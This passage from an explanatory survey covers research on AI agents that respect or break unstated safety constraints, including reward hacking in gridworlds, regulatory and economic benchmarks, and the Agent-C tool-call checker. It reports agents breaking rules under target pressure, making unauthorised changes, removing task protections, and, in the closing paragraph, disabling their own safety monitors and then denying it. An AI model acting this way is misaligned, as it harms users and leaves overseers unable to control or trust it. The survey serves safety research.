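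Little work from 2025 and 2026 has taken these methods further. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the most direct attempt to scale up attainable utility preservation, and it replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from language models. In a text-based game, this method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing reward. But it adjusts the strength of the penalty after each step according to whether the step did harm, so it needs a harm signal, which the original methods did not need.

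The gridworlds have lasted better than the penalties. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned them into text and gave them to four language models without mentioning goals or safety. In the box environment, the models' visible scores were 6 to 10 points higher than their hidden ones. The researchers do not consider this gap large, but leaving the box in a corner lowers the hidden score by 10 points, so the models probably left it somewhere harmful in most runs. Further training of smaller models on the visible reward, in other gridworlds, did not correct such problems. Researchers now also measure side effects in office software. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents made changes the user had not authorised in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

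*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies a deeper limitation of these penalties: they protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. A robot that locks a cupboard and keeps the key can still do everything it could before, even if nobody else can get in.

### Three assumptions at the river

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward was right for the training environment, inference from the state assumes that a human acted on purpose in the past, and side-effect penalties assume that disruption is bad by default. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) expresses the first two methods in the same notation, as evidence about one set of reward weights, so a robot could use both methods, which fail in different circumstances.

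Inverse reward design would make the agent avoid any unfamiliar kind of bridge, even a safe one. But if the designer had tested the agent at this river and overlooked the danger, the method would treat the short bridge as approved.

To infer constraints from the state of its environment, an agent would need traces of past behaviour, such as a worn path to the long bridge and tall grass in front of the short one. These would suggest that people avoid the short bridge, though they might just prefer the view from the long one. A newly built village would have no such traces.

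A side-effect penalty would help if the agent could predict that the bridge might collapse, because a collapse would cut off many states. Nobody would need to tell the agent that bridges are worth keeping. But if the bridge is solid in the agent's model, the agent predicts no disruption and walks across.

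## Language-model agents: constraints stated in words or left unsaid

An agent that runs on a large language model might avoid a rickety bridge without being warned, because its training text describes many bridge collapses. Designers could leave many limits unstated if they could rely on this, but tests from 2026 suggest that they can't yet. Researchers started with an easier problem, in which the agent has to understand a limit stated in a sentence.

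### From a sentence to a cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a set of simulated environments. In the grid version, an agent collects objects while obeying one of 984 sentences written by online workers. Some sentences limit how often the agent may enter a type of terrain, and some set a minimum distance from it. Others depend on earlier events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

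Each sentence determines both the cost and the budget. For example, one worker allowed the agent to walk on lava up to five times, so each step on lava has a cost of 1 and the budget is 5.

The agent consists of two networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes the sentence and the cells around the agent as input, marks the forbidden cells on a map, and predicts the budget. The second chooses actions using the map and a running count of violations. To train the interpreter, the researchers had an agent move at random and compared the interpreter's maps with the simulator's true costs. They then trained the second network using only the interpreter's predictions.

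For the final test, Yang and colleagues used new maps, new sentences and a different reward, in which a key that had been worth 3 points now lost the agent 3. They gave the agent no cost signal. It earned up to 11 times as much reward as alternatives such as a single network that processed the sentence and the view together, and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. It could also obey two sentences at once, because the researchers could add the two marked maps together. They acknowledge that absolute scores were still far from good. The new sentences also described the same kinds of hazard as the training sentences, so the test did not show whether the agent could avoid other kinds.

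The interpreter needs true costs for its training, which means that somebody has to define them. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, avoid this by using language models that have already learned from large amounts of text. Their method predicts the cost of each step as follows:

1. A GPT model rewrites the user's sentence as a short, clear prohibition.
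2. Software describes the agent's situation in words, using fixed templates.
3. A second language model, BERT, turns the prohibition and the description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
4. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the step gets a cost of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

PPO-Lagrangian then trains the agent on these predicted costs. The method performed well on a grid and on a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium. However, a description can be close in meaning to a constraint without describing a violation. "The agent walks past the old bridge" resembles "Stay off the old bridge" almost as closely as "The agent is on the old bridge" does, so the method would treat both as violations with a low threshold. The templates are another weak point, since a hazard they never mention cannot match any sentence.

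Both methods need someone to state the constraint. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* instead uses a CMDP whose constraint is inferred from examples of good and bad runs. The method labels every step in a good run as safe and every step in a bad run as a violation, trains a function to predict these labels, and then trains a policy that loses reward for predicted violations.

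The test used a 5×5 grid, where the agent read its position as a sentence such as "You are in room (2, 3)". The grid had one dangerous room at first, and a second appeared partway through training. The table shows the results after that change, for a simple agent and for one based on DistilBERT, a small language model. A safe success is a run that reaches the goal without entering a dangerous room.

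| Constraint | Simple agent: violations per run | Simple agent: safe successes | DistilBERT: violations per run | DistilBERT: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | 19% | 2.18 | 29% |
| Written by hand | 1.86 | 21% | 0.04 | 90% |
| Learned | 1.52 | 23% | 0 | 20% |

The DistilBERT agent never broke its learned constraint, but it seldom reached the goal. The hand-written constraint gave a much better result. The simple agent's learned constraint was a table of probabilities for each room and direction, so people had no sentence to read and correct. The researchers also used the true danger zones to sort the examples, which means someone already knew the rule.

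### Deleting the safety steps from a request

Language-model agents mostly act through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to unlock a door or pay a refund. Users rarely list every precaution the agent should take. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiSafetyBench, a benchmark that tests whether models add the missing precautions themselves. It covers online banking, remote healthcare and smart homes, with rules from a European payments directive, an American health-privacy rule and a European security standard.

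The researchers built each task in three stages:

1. GPT-5 mini extracts rules from the regulation and writes them in temporal logic. Each rule either requires a check before a sensitive action or requires a follow-up after some event. Software removes rules that refer to tools that don't exist, and the researchers keep only the rules that they all approve.
2. A search program builds a correct sequence of tool calls, one call at a time. If a call cannot run or would break a rule, the program goes back and tries another.
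3. Software deletes the safety steps from the sequence, and a language model turns the remaining steps into a user's request. A second model checks that the request contains no hints about the missing steps.

In one example, the correct sequence creates a user, verifies the user and then grants access. The rule is:

> ¬((¬verify) U grant)

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula rules out any run in which the agent grants access without first completing verification. With the verification step deleted, the request becomes "Create a user and grant them access", and a model that follows it exactly will break the rule.

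The search program is important because a language model tends to write predictable tests. When GPT-5 mini wrote the smart-home sequences itself, its sequences left out 20% of the tools needed for safety, while the search program used all of them.

The benchmark has 240 tasks in 120 pairs. In each pair, one request gives only the desired outcome, and the other also lists the steps, except the safety steps. The model receives the request, a description of the tools and the full text of the regulation, and writes a short program. It passes if the program achieves the outcome and follows every rule. To pass, the model therefore has to recognize that a regulation it has been given applies to a request that doesn't mention it.

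Song and colleagues tested 13 models, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 series, Llama 3.1 8B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's coding models. GPT-5 did almost perfectly in the banking setting, which has four safety tools. In the smart-home setting, which has ten, it passed 75% of the tasks that listed the steps but 28% of those that gave only the outcome. More capable models in the GPT-5 series tended to break fewer rules, but Gemini Pro often did worse than the smaller Gemini Flash.

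A model can score low without behaving unsafely. Gemini Flash failed 80% of the outcome-only smart-home tasks because it misused tools or invented them. Song and colleagues argue that GPT-5's drop from 75% to 28% reflects a shift towards unsafe behaviour, but harder planning may explain some of it. Their clearest evidence for such a shift comes from a different model and domain. In healthcare, Gemini Pro more often completed the task while breaking a rule when it was given only the outcome. The benchmark also checks only the order of tool calls, so it would not detect a transfer of far too much money.

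### A household robot that nobody warns

*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and unstated constraints. Language models controlled a one-armed robot in a simulated home, choosing one action at a time. The instructions either included the safety constraints, such as cleaning a bowl before putting an apple in it, or gave only the task. A run counted as a success if the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

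| Model | Success with stated constraints | Success with unstated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 1.33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | 0% |
| Six Qwen models (3 to 32 billion parameters) | 0–20% | 0% |

Two other ways of prompting GPT-5 mini raised its success rate to 27–29% when the constraints were stated, but the rate stayed below 3% when they were not.

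The models know more about safety than this result suggests. Some constraints have deadlines, such as turning off a tap within three steps, and a model could know to turn off the tap without being able to guess the deadline. The tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to safety, because the robot had to search for objects and could hold only one at a time. When the researchers removed both difficulties, GPT-5 mini's success rate with stated constraints rose from 24% to 45%. The benchmark has only 25 tasks, and the OpenAI models tested were mostly small versions, so it provides little evidence about the largest models.

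### Agents under pressure to meet a target

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested somewhat newer models in simulated economies. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which an agent does a job such as managing a fund, setting wages or pricing deliveries. They measured the share of an agent's actions that broke a rule, leaving out cases in which it took no action. The rates were:

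- GLM-5: 8.5%
- GPT-5.4: 10.7%
- GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max: mostly between 24% and 29%
- Qwen2.5-7B: 40.6%

The benchmark includes both stated and unstated limits. In the wage cases, for instance, the prompt gives the legal minimum. The pressure to break the rule can come from a user who asks for a violation, another character who pushes for one, or just a target the agent has to meet. Even with only a target, between 10% and 30% of actions broke a rule, depending on the model.

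The table shows violation rates for two rules. The first limits how much of a fund can be in a single asset.

| Rule | Pressure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one asset | Only a target | 2% | 92% | 55% | 31% |
| Limit on one asset | User asks for a violation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum wage | Only a target | 0% | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| Minimum wage | User asks for a violation | 44% | 96% | 100% | 82% |

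A request to break the limit made the agents safer in the fund case, perhaps because it reminded them that there was a limit, but less safe in the wage case. A safety test with only harmful requests would have missed the fund problem.

Ling and colleagues also had agents work for 30 periods and raised the target every ten periods. All eight models kept to the fund limit in the first ten. When the target became impossible to reach within the limit, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, while agents with a fixed target had no violations. GPT-5.4, one of the safest models overall, broke the limit in every decision after the increase. In a similar test with wages, it never paid less than the legal minimum, but five of the other models did. A model that obeys one rule under pressure may still break another, and a short test under easy conditions can miss such violations.

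### Having the model write its own constraints

One remedy is to have the model think about safety before it acts. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, deal with agents that cause harm because they pursue a goal too hard. In one of their examples, an agent that is supposed to delete tasks finds that some are protected, and tries to remove the protection. Their method has two parts:

1. The model takes the role of a safety expert, looks for risks in the task and writes three to five specific constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". These become part of its instructions.
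2. The model proposes several possible actions. It combines the best ones and revises the worst, and GPT-4o then chooses an action that is both safe and effective. If every option breaks a constraint, the agent stops.

With GPT-4 as the agent, unsafe behaviour fell from 22.22% to 6.99% of runs on tasks with simulated tools, while the helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28. In a second test, the agent repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the share of runs in which the tweets became more toxic fell from 76% to 36.73%.

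Much of the benefit seems to come from writing the constraints, which alone reduced the toxicity figure to 41.66%. The figures for unsafe behaviour are less reliable, because the paper's comparison of the two parts gives a rate of 0.69% for the full method with GPT-4, not 6.99%. The method is also slower. In one test, a version that generated three initial options needed about five times as many calls to the model as the ordinary agent.

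With this method, nobody has to know the rule in advance, but the model has to think of it. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model to write the constraints matters, although they say the method is not very sensitive to it. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, tweets became more toxic in 56% of runs without constraints, 52% with constraints from a Qwen model and 36% with constraints from a larger Llama model. All the agents in these experiments used older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), so newer ones might write better constraints or need them less.

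### Checking every tool call

If someone already knows the rule, software can enforce it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that works much like a shield. A shop might require the agent to identify a customer before it looks up an order. The rule as written in Agent-C's formal language also requires the order to belong to that customer.

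When the model proposes a tool call, a logic program checks whether the calls so far, including the new one, can still satisfy the rules. If they can't, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model write another. After too many failed attempts, it returns an error. The researchers prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks the rules. Unlike the shields built from games against the environment, Agent-C needs no model of how the world responds, since its rules concern the agent's own calls and records it can look up.

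Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. All the agents had the company's policy in their instructions. In the table, which covers ordinary customers, "completed" means the agent did the task without breaking the policy.

| Model and company | Followed policy: alone | Followed policy: with Agent-C | Completed: alone | Completed: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
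| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

When the researchers added customers who tried to get around the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 77.4% of cases overall and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both rates rose to 100%. In one case, a customer demanded a refund to a different account from the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions said refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card.

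The perfect scores measure compliance with the same policies that Agent-C enforces, which makes them less surprising. If the policy had not covered refunds, Agent-C would have let the payment through. A language model can help write the formal rules, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a written policy to work from. With its translation of the shop's policy, a small Qwen model did as well as it did with hand-written rules.

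Agent-C therefore needs someone to know the rule, while the method of Wan and colleagues doesn't. At the river, Agent-C would block every attempt to cross the old bridge once somebody had forbidden it. A model that writes its own constraints might avoid the bridge without a warning, but it might also fail to think of the danger or ignore its own constraint. The two methods could be combined, with a model suggesting rules, a person approving them, and software enforcing them. This would still miss any danger that neither the model nor the person thought of.

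### Knowing a limit and acting on it

There is good evidence that language models have learned many limits that their users leave out. GPT-4 could write useful constraints when the software prompted it to, and it behaved more safely afterwards. All eight models in the simulated economies refused a user's request to break the fund limit, including models that broke it in most cases when given only a target. The models seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it while pursuing another goal.

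Better reminders would not solve the whole problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke the airline's policy in about 30% of ordinary cases even when they were given the policy. Models also can't work out some limits from general knowledge, such as a company's refund rules or a three-step deadline for turning off a tap. A fairer test of common sense would first ask a model to list the dangers in a task, then check whether it avoids the ones it listed. This would show whether a model failed to recognize a danger or recognized it and still didn't avoid it, which call for different remedies.

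The problem persists, although more capable models may do better. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than any model in these benchmarks, and OpenAI does not yet know whether they were following instructions too eagerly or trying to avoid oversight.
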